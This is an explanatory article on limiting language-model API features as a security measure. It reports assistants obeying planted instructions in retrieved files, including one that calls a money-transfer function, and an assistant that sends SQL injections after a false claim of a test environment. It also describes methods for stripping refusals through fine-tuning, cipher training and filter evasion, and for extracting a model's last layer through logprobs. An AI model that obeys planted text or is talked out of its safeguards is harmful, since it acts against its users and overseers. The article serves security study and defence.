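# Limiting what language-model APIs and features can do, as a security measure

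## What a language-model endpoint exposes and what least privilege asks

A large language model is a program that takes text and generates more text. Most people who use one don't run it on their own machines, but reach it through a company's application programming interface (API), a set of internet addresses to which other programs send requests, or through a product built on an API. Each address is an endpoint, and the company that runs the model decides what it accepts and returns. An endpoint may only return text, or it may also let the model search the web, read a mailbox, run programs and keep notes on earlier conversations.

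Limiting what a system can do is one of the oldest security measures in computing. It can help secure language models because a model that cannot send email, for example, cannot leak a password that way. It is harder to determine whether the password could leak some other way, or whether an attacker wanted it in the first place.

### A request and what providers add to it

The smallest request holds a piece of text, such as a sentence to translate, and the response holds another. An endpoint that offers only this is a text-only endpoint. Providers and product builders have added a good deal to it:

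- Caller-set instructions: the caller, meaning the person or program that sends the request, supplies standing directions that the model receives ahead of everything else.
- Many turns: each request carries the conversation so far, so a caller can work towards something over several exchanges.
- Token probabilities: a model writes in tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word, and gives every candidate for the next token a probability. Some endpoints return those numbers along with the text.
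- Fine-tuning: the caller uploads examples, and the provider trains a private copy of the model further on them.
- Retrieval: software looks up documents related to the question and pastes passages from them into the request.
- Tools: functions outside the model, such as sending email or fetching a page, run when the model asks for them.
- Code execution: the model writes a program and a computer runs it, which makes this the most general tool of all.
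- Memory: the system saves notes from one conversation and inserts them into later ones.
- Images and audio, as input or output.
- Displayed links and pages: the product turns the model's text into something with clickable links and pictures.

Full chat access is the general form. The caller sets the instructions, holds a multi-turn conversation and may use tools and other functions.

A language model uses a tool by writing text that ordinary code acts on, so the model never sends an email itself. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) describes the usual arrangement. A developer tells the model to write a line in a special format, with the search terms in brackets, whenever it needs to search the user's mail. Code scans the model's output for that format, runs the search and puts the results into the next request. The developer can remove the tool by deleting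 that code.

Displayed links and pictures can also carry data out, because a web address can contain data. If the model writes a picture's address with a user's private data added to the end, the user's browser requests the picture without the user clicking anything, which sends the data to whoever runs the server. Getting private data out of a system to an attacker, in this or any other way, is called exfiltration.

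### Fewer kinds of data, fewer actions, fewer tasks

An operator can reduce what an endpoint exposes in three ways, which people often confuse. The operator can accept and return fewer kinds of data, for instance by dropping images, audio or token probabilities. It can allow fewer actions, such as sending mail or running code. Or it can offer fewer tasks, such as only summarizing text.

Restricting a model in one of these ways does not restrict it in the others. A text-only endpoint accepts and returns only text and takes no actions, but its range of tasks is fully general, so a caller can ask it for a sonnet, a tax calculation or a computer virus. A single-task feature offers one operation under instructions the user cannot set, but it may still read an entire mailbox and display images from anywhere on the web.

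The benefit of limiting a model's actions is clearest with a jailbreak, a request worded to make a model produce what its developers trained it to refuse. Natanzi and Tang (2026) point out in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that a jailbreak of a chatbot without tools may produce forbidden text, while the same jailbreak of a connected system can become a command to read, write, send or execute. Removing tools makes the worst outcome less severe, but it does not prevent the jailbreak from producing forbidden text.

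### Least privilege and the confused deputy

An operator can decide what to cut by applying the principle of least privilege. In their 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. The main reason was to limit the damage from accidents and errors. Fewer privileges also mean fewer ways for privileged programs to interact by mistake, and fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. The military's "need-to-know" rule is an example of this principle.

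The tutorial pairs this with a principle of fail-safe defaults, under which a system refuses access unless someone has granted it. A mistake in a list of permissions tends to cause a refusal that users complain about, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions allows something that nobody notices in normal use. For a feature built on a language model, the two principles suggest starting with no access and adding only what the job needs. A button that summarises a support ticket needs to read one ticket and return text, but it doesn't need memory, web search or a mail account.

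Least privilege has a limit, though, which *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) illustrates. It describes a compiler (a program that translates source code) at the timesharing company Tymshare. Users could give the compiler the name of a file in which to put debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a file in its home directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write to any file there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write to that file, the operating system allowed the write, and the billing records were lost.

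The compiler had permission to write to the billing file, but the user did not. Hardy explained that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and could not specify which it was using for a given write. A program in this position is called a confused deputy because someone with fewer rights can trick it into misusing its own. Checking for the billing file's name would not have solved the problem, since the directory held other sensitive files and engineers would add more. Hardy proposed using capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each identify a file and permit access to it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the debugging file, the compiler holds another for the statistics file, and each write uses one or the other.

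Least privilege alone would have helped only partly, because a program can misuse even the privileges it needs. The compiler needed to write only the statistics file but had a licence for a whole directory, so a narrower licence would have protected the billing records. A user could still have ruined the statistics file by typing in its name, as Hardy reminds anyone who tries to solve the problem without capabilities.

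Willison applied the idea to assistants built on language models. Such an assistant has its user's authority over mail and files, and it also reads text from strangers. If a stranger's email contains a line telling the assistant to delete all messages, and the user asks for a summary of new mail, the model may treat that line as if the user had written it. In prompt injection, as this is called, the model follows instructions planted in material it reads. The problem is worse than in Hardy's case, because the compiler received the file name as a separate input. A language model receives the user's request and the stranger's email as one run of text, and nothing in it reliably shows whose authority a sentence carries.

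Willison proposed a strict form of least privilege. A model that reads untrusted text should not be able to take any action that an outsider could abuse. If it can also access private data, it should call only services trusted not to leak that data, and produce no outbound links or images. Willison called these rules extremely limiting and thought they would rule out most of what people want from an assistant.

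### Three attackers

Which restrictions matter depends on who is attacking. The attacker may be the caller, who typically wants something the provider refuses to supply: dangerous instructions, a product's hidden system prompt, or large amounts of computing at someone else's expense. When the harm lies in the text of the answer, as it often does, removing the email tool doesn't prevent it.

A content author is someone other than the caller who writes text that the model will read, such as an email, a web page or a support ticket. When a content author attacks, the caller is the victim. This attacker usually cannot see the model's answer, so they can steal something only if the system acts or carries data out. Cutting actions and displayed links limits both routes. Natanzi and Tang list seven types of attacker with the defences that suit each, and name least privilege only against this one.

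A rival who wants to copy the model can do it by sending many queries and using the answers, without access to a mailbox or a tool. The rival's success depends on how many answers they can collect and how much information each one carries. Token probabilities are therefore very useful to the rival, though they hardly matter to someone writing a malicious email. One person can take on more than one of these roles. Someone might start as an ordinary caller, find out how a product treats web pages, and then plant one.

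### Enforced and learned restrictions

An enforced restriction is a limit imposed by code outside the model, and it holds whatever the model outputs. If no code connects the model to a mail server, the model can't send email, however a request is worded. A learned restriction depends on the model following its instructions or training. An example is a standing instruction to summarise tickets and discuss nothing else. Whether the model follows it also depends on the rest of the model's input, some of which an attacker may have written.

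Enforced restrictions fail when the designer overlooks a path, for example by blocking email but leaving image addresses open. Once someone finds the path, an engineer can close it. Learned restrictions fail some fraction of the time, and an attacker who can try a few hundred variations will probably get past one that fails once in a hundred. Saltzer and Schroeder similarly distinguished mechanisms that prevent mistakes from mechanisms that protect, since a safeguard that users can deliberately bypass helps prevent accidents but does little to stop an adversary.

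### How to measure exposure

Security tests of language models usually report an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. *Identifying and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Applications* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured it as the share of queries whose responses served the attacker's aim. The paper tested a shopping chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and could only answer questions, using a product database. When an outsider tampered with the database to make the chatbot produce toxic replies, human graders counted the attack as successful in 78 to 84 percent of cases with GPT-3.5 and 88 to 100 percent with GPT-4, compared with none without tampering. Those models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The test still shows that an attacker can control what users read even when the system has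 no power to act.

The same experiments also show that an attack's measured success rate can depend on the grader. In a different attack, a dishonest developer altered users' questions to GPT-4 to favour one product. Human graders put the success rate at 99 percent, while an automatic grader put it at 67 percent.

An attack success rate also doesn't measure how much harm each success does. Suppose 1,000 emails with planted instructions reach an assistant, and the model follows the instructions in 100 of them. If the assistant has a tool for sending mail, that means 100 possible leaks. Removing the tool leaves the model just as easy to mislead, but the same 100 emails then produce wrong summaries and no leaks by mail. The rate of followed instructions is 10 percent in both cases, while the rate of possible leaks by mail falls from 10 percent to zero. If better training instead halved the number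 of emails the model follows and the tool stayed in place, 50 possible leaks would remain.

An attack success rate means little unless we know which attacker goal the testers counted and which ways of sending data out remained open. If the product loads images from any address, those 100 summaries may still leak data. A wrong summary can also do harm without a leak, for example by persuading someone to pay a false invoice. Restrictions improve security but lower utility, the share of legitimate tasks the system still completes. Users who wanted the assistant to answer their mail must now do it themselves.

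### What removing features did for ordinary software

The evidence for limiting features in ordinary software is older and more extensive than for language models, and on the whole favourable. Michael Howard of Microsoft argued early for installing only the features one needs. In *Fending Off Future Attacks by Reducing Attack Surface* (2003), he wrote that the aim was to leave less code open to future attack. A system's attack surface is the set of ways an attacker can get in and do damage.

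In the same year, *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, by Howard, Pincus and Wing, turned the idea into a score for Windows. They listed 20 kinds of opening, weighted each one and added up the weights. An open network socket counted 1.0. A background service counted 0.4, plus 0.8 if it ran by default and 0.9 if it ran with administrator rights, so the score covered privileges as well as features. Following Microsoft's security checklists lowered the score of Windows NT 4.0 from 598.3 to 395.4, about a third, and that of Windows 2000 from 342.2 to 305.1, about 11 percent. The Code Red worm did not affect machines in these locked-down configurations.

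The three cautioned against relying on the total because it adds up different kinds of things, so two systems with opposite weaknesses can get the same score. They also thought it was a mistake to compare Windows with Linux this way. The same caution applies to models, where an endpoint with eight functions is not twice as exposed as one with four.

Vulnerabilities do seem to be concentrated in exposed code. *Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces* (2015) used crash records to estimate which program files in Windows 8 were exposed. The exposed files made up 48.4 percent of the total and contained 94.6 percent of the known vulnerabilities.

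Other researchers have deleted unused code outright, a practice known as debloating. In *Less is More* (2019), Amin Azad, Laperdrix and Nikiforakis debloated four popular web applications, including WordPress and the software behind Wikipedia. They recorded which code ran while scripts followed online tutorials, clicked at random, crawled the pages and scanned for weaknesses, then removed the rest. Removing whole files cut the code by 33.1 percent on average, and removing single functions cut it by 46.8 percent. In the best case, debloating also removed about half or somewhat more of the known vulnerabilities. In *Minimalist* (2023), Jahanshahi, Amin Azad and colleagues tested a later tool on 12 versions of four such applications. It removed 18 percent of the code and 38 percent of 45 known vulnerabilities.

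Amin Azad and colleagues also found that disabling a feature gives less protection than deleting it. Attackers had exploited a WordPress plugin on sites that had disabled it, because the code was still on the server. Similarly, hiding a function from a product's menus doesn't stop attackers from using it if the endpoint still accepts requests for it.

These figures don't apply directly to language models, for two reasons. First, deleting a faulty function removes the fault, but deleting an assistant's mail tool removes only one consequence of the model's fault, which is that it follows instructions planted in text it reads. Second, the figures count vulnerabilities that were already known. *A Broad Comparative Evaluation of Software Debloating Tools* (2023) observes that patching those is generally cheaper and less risky, so the main reason to debloat is to remove flaws nobody has found yet.

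Removing code can even help an attacker. Many debloating studies had measured success by counting gadgets, short runs of machine instructions already present in a program that an attacker can chain together into an attack. Brown and Pande (2019), in *Is Less Really More?*, debloated 13 software packages in 21 ways, and the number of gadgets fell every time. But removing source code changes how the compiler arranges the rest, which creates new gadgets. In one function of the file-transfer library libcurl, deleting eight lines removed one gadget and introduced two. In each of the 21 cases, new gadgets made up at least about a third of those remaining, and in 12 cases they were the majority. In four cases, the attacker could perform kinds of computation that the original program had not allowed. Brown and Pande concluded that the total is irrelevant to an attacker, who needs only enough of the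 right gadgets, and proposed measuring what the remaining gadgets make possible.

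## New functions on the GPT-4 API, tested in 2023

In late 2023 OpenAI was adding functions to its GPT-4 API, so researchers could compare the same model with and without them. In *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs*, Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues (2023), mostly from the AI safety research organisation FAR AI, attacked three of these functions: fine-tuning, function calling and knowledge retrieval. Function calling let the model use tools supplied by a developer, and knowledge retrieval let it draw on uploaded files. OpenAI offered both through its Assistants API, which was for building assistants into other products.

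Newer models have replaced GPT-4, so the study's success rates are out of date. Its comparisons are still useful because they separate the effect of an added function from what the model would have done without it.

### Fine-tuning and refusals

A caller with fine-tuning access might train away a model's refusals. Pelrine and colleagues sent 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set, to GPT-4 before and after fine-tuning it on various kinds of data. An untuned copy of GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the harmfulness rate was the share of answers that scored 5.

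OpenAI's moderation filter for GPT-4 training files rejected files of 10 and 100 openly harmful examples but accepted every benign file. The table gives the harmfulness rates after training, with and without a prompting aid.

| Training data | Examples | With prompting aid | Without aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned GPT-4) | 0 | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary instructions and answers | 1,000 | 1.3% | 0.0% |
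| Safe answers to sensitive questions | 100 | 71.2% | 37.3% |
| Book passages to complete | 10,000 | 34.4% | 23.3% |
| Book passages, then ordinary instructions | 11,000 | 80.8% | 3.5% |

The aid was a simple jailbreak. After each request, the researchers added the opening words of a compliant answer, which encourages a model to continue that answer. Untuned GPT-4 almost always resisted it, so the high rates come from the tuning and the aid together. Untuned GPT-3.5, an older model, was much more vulnerable, and the aid alone raised its rate from 12.7 to 63.7 percent.

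The 100 benign examples paired sensitive questions with safe answers. In one, a user asks whether Mexicans are uncivilised and the answer rejects the idea. After tuning on these examples, the model gave harmful answers 37.3 percent of the time, even when the caller used no special wording.

Training on the book passages made GPT-4 less cautious but also less useful, and it often repeated or evaded the question. The researchers guessed that a second round of training, on ordinary instructions, would restore its helpfulness and leave its refusals weak. The resulting model complied fully with 80.8 percent of the requests with the aid and 3.5 percent without it. A safety test that used only plain requests would therefore have made the most compliant model in the table look nearly harmless.

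The same ordinary instructions had almost no effect on their own. Benign data could therefore remove GPT-4's refusals but did not always do so, and the study does not establish why. Pelrine and colleagues mention one proposed explanation, that fine-tuning puts a thin layer of behaviour over a mostly unchanged model, and that new training can replace a cautious layer with a neutral one. But if that were right, 1,000 ordinary instructions should have had more effect. *TamperBench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on safety training, still uses book text to check for this effect, tuning models on 1,350 harmless book examples.

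### The 15 examples

The study's most quoted figure, that 15 harmful examples were enough to remove safeguards, comes from a narrower test in which the researchers tried to make GPT-4 spread misinformation about Hillary Clinton. They generated hostile, conspiracy-minded answers to questions about her and hid 15 of them among 2,269 harmless examples to get past the filter. When asked 20 new questions about her, untuned GPT-4 gave one negative answer and the tuned model gave six. With 30 hostile examples, all 20 answers were negative.

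This test measured slant about one politician, so it is not evidence that 15 examples would make a model explain how to build a bomb. The model tuned on 30 hostile examples scored 83.0 percent on a standard general-knowledge exam, and untuned GPT-4 scored 82.2 percent, so a routine quality check would not have revealed the tampering.

The attacker is the developer who tuned the model, and the victims are the people who use it. An outsider could also carry out the attack if the developer trains on conversations that users wrote, since the 15 examples were only about 0.7 percent of the file. In a similar test, the researchers tuned GPT-4 to put a web address of their choosing into example code, and it did so in three of four attempts. Someone who copied the code could have downloaded a virus.

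Fine-tuning also made GPT-4 more likely to reveal private data. After training on 10 real email addresses mixed with harmless examples, the model gave correct addresses for 10 of 20 other AI researchers, though anyone could have guessed eight of those 10 from the person's name and employer.

### A food-delivery assistant with functions

To test function calling, Pelrine and colleagues built an assistant for an imaginary food-delivery service. It could call functions to show the menu, order a dish and check whether a customer was due a refund. The attacker was a customer, who could only type messages.

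When the customer asked for the full list of functions with their parameters, the assistant supplied it. The customer could use the list to find what to attack, even though it was not secret. The customer then asked the assistant to order a dish called "asdf" in the quantity "asdf". The function's description specified a number for the quantity, but the assistant passed the text along and reported a successful order.

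Next the customer, posing as a security tester, asked the assistant for SQL injections to try on the ordering function. These are inputs containing database commands that poorly written software may run. The assistant wrote 10 but at first declined to send them, warning that they could damage a real database. The customer replied that this was a test environment, and the assistant sent them all. The malicious inputs reached the function, but the demonstration did not show damage to a database, which would also require the function to run the commands.

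The researchers advised developers to treat any function GPT-4 can call as if it were open to the public. If the ordering function itself rejects anything other than a listed dish and a whole number, it matters much less how easily the assistant can be deceived. Such a check is an enforced restriction. The assistant's tendency not to send the database attacks was a learned one, and a single false sentence was enough to make it send them.

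### One planted line, with and without a money-transfer function

In the retrieval tests, the attacker was the author of the uploaded content. The researchers uploaded the Wikipedia article on Hillary Clinton after adding an instruction not to summarise the file and to write "SQUAWK!" instead. When the user asked for a summary, the assistant did so. A subtler instruction was to present the information in a negative light without mentioning the instruction. The assistant then described a career marred by controversy and added doubts about Clinton's religious views that were not in the article.

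The planted line worked anywhere in the document if retrieval passed that part to the model. If the user asked only about a section without the line, the assistant never received it and summarised normally. Retrieving less text therefore gave some protection, but users couldn't rely on it because they couldn't know which sections were safe.

The researchers then gave an assistant a function for transferring money. The user again asked for a summary of a file. The file contained a story about a surprise for a girlfriend and a game with play money, along with a request to transfer 100,000 to a given account. The assistant called the function.

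In both tests, the user asked for a summary and the model obeyed instructions that a stranger had planted in the text. The user got a bad summary in the first test, but would have lost money in the second, where the assistant had a transfer function. The planted text was worded differently in each test, so this was not a controlled experiment, but only the second assistant could move money.

Pelrine and colleagues also tried a defence that left the function in place. They added a warning to the assistant's instructions that the function moved real money and that any use must match the user's intentions, and this stopped the transfer. The same kind of warning in the function's description did not, which suggests that GPT-4 gave more weight to its main instructions. The researchers expected a better-written file to get around the warning. Removing the function would have stopped that file too,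 but the assistant could then no longer have made payments.

### Whether any added function creates a vulnerability

Pelrine and colleagues concluded that any addition to what an API exposes can create new vulnerabilities, and that developers should test each new API even when the model behind it is unchanged. They found a weakness in all three functions they examined, which is good evidence that additions can create vulnerabilities but much weaker evidence of how much risk they add. Only the fine-tuning tests compared rates before and after. The function and retrieval tests showed that attacks worked but didn't measure how often.

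The researchers also tried, without success, to use functions and uploaded files to jailbreak GPT-4. They suspected that the model might give more weight to a function's output or an uploaded file than to a user's message. They built a function that labeled every request safe, another that returned harmful requests for the model to carry out, and a company policy file that ordered the assistant to answer everything. Functions and files increased what a misled model could do, but in these attempts they did not weaken GPT-4's refusals. The researchers recommended repeating the test on later models, because training a model to use functions could accidentally introduce the weakness.

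The case against retrieval also applies to text-only endpoints. A user who pastes the same Clinton article into one gives the model the same planted line. Any text from a stranger carries this risk, though retrieval makes exposure more likely because the user may never see the passage. A text-only endpoint has no equivalent to fine-tuning, which lets the caller alter the model that is supposed to refuse harmful requests.

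OpenAI shut down the Assistants API on 26 August 2026, after giving a year's notice in *Assistants API beta deprecation* (2025). According to OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide*, the replacement, the Responses API, adds web search, computer use, and MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside tools). An assistant built on it can do more than the food-delivery assistant could, so a developer who wants to limit the assistant has more functions to leave out.

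### Attacks on fine-tuning services since 2023

The 2023 results were part of a wider pattern. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) described work in which fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10 examples, costing less than 20 cents, broke its safeguards. It warned that fine-tuning APIs bring the risks of closed models, whose weights (internal numbers) the company keeps private, closer to those of models that anyone can download and modify.

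Providers responded with more checks. Microsoft screens training data on its Azure cloud service, then tests the tuned model for harmful answers before a customer can deploy it. OpenAI also runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models, according to its *Safety checks*. Attackers have looked for training data that passes the screening and tuned models that pass the safety tests.

In 2024 Halawi and colleagues used harmless text to teach GPT-4 a cipher, then trained it on harmful exchanges written in that cipher. They mixed in refusals in ordinary English so that the model behaved well when tested in English. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) lists four defences that this attack defeated: screening the training data, adding safety examples to it, testing the finished model and filtering its answers.

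More fundamentally, a filter that examines one item at a time cannot detect an attack if no single item reveals it, and a better filter of the same kind would not help much. *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs* (2025) demonstrated such attacks on OpenAI models. The tuned models answered harmful multiple-choice questions, including some about making explosives.

*No, of Course I Can!* (2025) shows how quickly attackers can defeat a defence. Several attacks that used harmless training data worked by changing the first few words of the model's answer so that it opened by agreeing. When the researchers had the original, untuned model write those words instead, the attacks' success rates fell from between 37 and 79 percent to roughly the level before tuning. The researchers then defeated this defence by training a model to begin every answer with a refusal and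 comply afterwards.

In *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025), Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, including some of the 2023 researchers, attacked newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They added jailbreak wording to harmful training examples and, where a provider screened the data, hid those examples among harmless ones. The tuned models gave detailed help with nearly any harmful request, and most of the OpenAI models they checked stayed about as capable as before. They argued that companies should assume that when they release a fine-tunable model, they are also releasing its "evil twin", which is equally capable but has no safeguards.

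### Auditing the training job

A more promising defence examines the whole training job. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave this task to an AI agent that could read the training file, question the model before and after tuning, write code and run safety tests. The agent audited eight attacks and five benign jobs, 20 times each. With all its tools, it caught 56.2 percent of the attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, compared with 23.1 percent when it could only read the training data.

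The agent had an advantage because it could adapt its questions to the attack. A cipher-trained model looks safe when tested with a standard set of harmful requests in English, much as the model with the 3.5 percent rate looked safe when asked plain questions in 2023. The agent worked out the cipher from the training file, used it to encode a harmful question, and decoded the answer.

The agent still missed about 44 percent of the attacks, and Egler and colleagues acknowledged that attackers could often evade it. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain because it is based on 100 audits of benign jobs, so 1 percent is a single audit. Some alarms over benign jobs were arguably correct, since harmless training had slightly weakened the model's safeguards. In such cases, a provider has to decide whether to block a customer who did nothing wrong.

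That problem became worse in 2026, when Yoon, Jeung and colleagues published *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs*. Their attack used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of fine-tuning in which each example contains a better and a worse answer to the same question. Their 10 examples were everyday questions, with a helpful answer marked as better than a refusal. An honest customer might submit the same file to stop a model from refusing harmless requests. After the tuning, all four OpenAI models they tested answered more than half of a set of harmful requests.

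Yoon and colleagues traced the effect to the way DPO training widens the gap in probability between the better and the worse answer. The model was already likely to give the helpful answers, so the easiest way to widen the gap was to make refusals less likely. They followed an open model's training step by step and found that refusals of harmful requests became less likely at the same time, although the training data contained no harmful requests.

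They also trained a small open model as an honest customer would, on safe questions that it had wrongly refused. Wrong refusals fell from 8.8 percent to 0.4 percent, as intended, but the share of harmful requests the model answered rose from about a tenth to nearly nine-tenths.

Defences had improved by then, at least against known attacks. OpenAI consistently blocked an older attack with 10 examples on its GPT-4.1 models, and AI auditors flagged three older attacks in most or all trials. But four of the five auditors never flagged the new training data, and the fifth flagged it 8 percent of the time. These auditors only read the data. A check that compared how often the model refused harmful requests before and after tuning would have a large change to detect, so the result is stronger evidence against inspecting the data than against testing the model.

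Stricter checks also burden legitimate customers. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, developers complained that the company had rejected harmless training files as unsafe without explaining why. Another developer wrote in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* that a model now failed even though its training data had passed before. A reply announced a fix. These complaints don't show how common the errors were.

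### OpenAI withdraws fine-tuning

In 2026 OpenAI began to remove fine-tuning altogether, having by then limited it to older models. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* listed the GPT-4.1 family, and its *Reinforcement fine-tuning* listed o4-mini for a method that trains a model by grading its answers. OpenAI closed self-service fine-tuning on 7 May to organisations that had never used it, and on 2 July to those that had not run a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027.

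OpenAI has not given security as a reason for withdrawing fine-tuning, so the withdrawal is not evidence that the company judged it too dangerous to offer. The withdrawal will still work as an enforced restriction, because once the service stops accepting training files, nobody can use even a harmless-looking one to weaken a model's refusals there. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models, which is due on 14 January 2027 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Customers with legitimate uses also lose the ability to fine-tune.

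An attacker without access to a fine-tuning API may still be able to get harmful answers by other means. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that cipher attacks, once associated with fine-tuning access, also work without it. An attacker can also download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its weights, and train it privately. Researchers have tried to build open-weight models whose safeguards survive further training, but *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that simple attacks can defeat these defences. Closing a fine-tuning API therefore protects the provider's own models from harmful fine-tuning, and the value of that protection depends on how much more capable they are than the best model an attacker can download.

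## Token probabilities and other controls removed from text endpoints

A text endpoint can also expose token probabilities and other controls. In 2024 Google and OpenAI restricted two options on their text endpoints after researchers used them to work out the last layer of commercial models. The attack needed no tools, uploaded files or fine-tuning access. It is mainly useful to a rival who wants to learn about a model, although some of the options that providers later removed had also helped callers seeking forbidden answers.

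### Logits, token probabilities and logit bias

Before a language model writes a token, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which may hold 100,000 tokens. A logit can be any real number. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. If a vocabulary had only three tokens, "Paris", "Lyon" and "Nice", with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be 66.5, 24.5 and 9.0 percent.

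APIs usually return the logarithms of the probabilities, or logprobs, which in this example are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. The gaps between logprobs are the same as those between the logits, but logprobs don't reveal the logits' overall level, because adding 5 to every logit would leave the probabilities unchanged.

Logit bias lets the caller add a number to the logits of chosen tokens before softmax. Adding 2 to the logit of "Nice" would make it as likely as "Paris", at 42 percent each. Developers use logit bias to block certain words or confine a model to a fixed set of answers. In early 2024 OpenAI's API accepted biases between −100 and 100 on up to 300 tokens and returned the logprobs of the five most likely tokens.

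### What many sets of logits reveal

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed that a caller could combine these two options to recover a model's last layer. They described a language model as

f(p) = softmax(W · g(p))

Here p is the prompt, and g is the model up to its last layer, which turns the prompt into a hidden vector of h numbers. W is the last layer, a fixed matrix with one row of h numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying W by the hidden vector gives the logits. The hidden dimension, h, is much smaller than the number of tokens in the vocabulary. In Meta's LLaMA models, for example, h is between 4,096 and 8,192, and there are 32,000 tokens.

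The logits cannot all vary independently because they are all computed from only h numbers. The table shows an invented model with four tokens and a hidden dimension of 2.

| Token | Row of W | Logit for prompt 1, hidden vector (1, 2) | Logit for prompt 2, hidden vector (3, 1) | Logit for prompt 3, hidden vector (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 10 |
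| D | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The attacker sees the logits but not W or the hidden vectors. The logits for prompt 3 equal twice the logits for prompt 1 plus the logits for prompt 2, and the logits for any further prompt would also be a weighted sum of the first two columns. Each column has four numbers, but the columns span only two dimensions, so the attacker can conclude that h is 2.

The attacker sends more than h random prompts, where h is the model's hidden dimension, and puts the resulting logits into a matrix. Singular value decomposition then gives the number of independent directions in the matrix and the strength of each. With a real model, rounding errors add many weak directions, so the attacker looks for a sudden drop in strength. On the open model Pythia-1.4B, whose hidden dimension is 2,048, the drop came at 2,047. The method was exact or off by one on five of the six open models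 tested. On GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768 because that model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

The same calculation recovers W, but only up to a transformation. In the invented model, the logits for the first two prompts form a matrix equal to W times an unknown two-by-two matrix, and the attacker can't separate the two factors. For example, doubling every number in W and halving every hidden vector would leave the logits the same, so no number of queries would reveal the change.

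### Getting the logits from an API, and the price

No commercial API that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned a full set of logits, so they used logit bias to collect them a few at a time. Suppose "Paris" is the most likely next token and "Oslo" is too unlikely to appear among the top five. The attacker adds a bias of 30 to "Oslo", which pushes it onto the list, and finds that its logprob is now 19 higher than that of "Paris". Subtracting the bias shows that the logit of "Oslo" is 11 below that of "Paris". Each query can measure four tokens this way, because the reference token, here "Paris", takes the fifth place. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would therefore take 25,000 queries per prompt, although finding only the model's hidden dimension, h, requires the logits of just slightly more than h tokens.

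With OpenAI's permission, the researchers tried the attack on five of its models, and OpenAI confirmed that all five hidden dimensions were correct.

| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
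| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The hidden dimension is a clue to a model's total size, which OpenAI had kept secret. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the last layer, which is useless on its own. They also saw no obvious way to extract the layer before it, because the rest of the model contains non-linear steps that this algebra cannot undo. They considered the result important because nobody had previously extracted precise information about a deployed model of this kind.

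*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) independently reported the same weakness. The team collected nearly 6,000 sets of outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo for less than $1,000. The drop in singular values came between 4,600 and 4,650, but they estimated the hidden dimension at 4,096, reasoning that faulty outputs could only have raised the measured number and that developers traditionally choose powers of two. The second reason is weak, because babbage-002 has a hidden dimension of 1,536, which is not a power of two. OpenAI asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish their own figure for gpt-3.5-turbo, so the estimate remains unconfirmed.

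### The changes of March 2024

Carlini's team described the disclosure in a blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). The team notified the affected companies in December 2023. Google changed its API after the standard 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both companies limited the use of logprobs and logit bias in the same query.

OpenAI's users worked out in a forum thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, that a bias no longer affected which tokens appeared in the list of logprobs. Users could now see the top 20 tokens instead of the top 5, but they could no longer choose which ones. The API therefore exposed less of the model even though it returned more numbers. The danger had come from combining two options that were each fairly harmless, so counting the API's options would not have revealed the problem or the fix.

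The change stopped the original attack, and the tool for it no longer works on OpenAI's API, according to notes on the researchers' code copied on the software index Ecosyste.ms. A slower attack remained possible without logprobs. An attacker can raise the bias on a token until the model just begins to choose it, and the bias required equals the gap between that token's logit and the highest one. The best attack of this kind took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 for the original. Carlini and colleagues estimated that having both logprobs and logit bias made the attack about ten times cheaper. At ten times the price, extracting the last layer of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct would cost about $20,000, which would do little to deter a rival laboratory.

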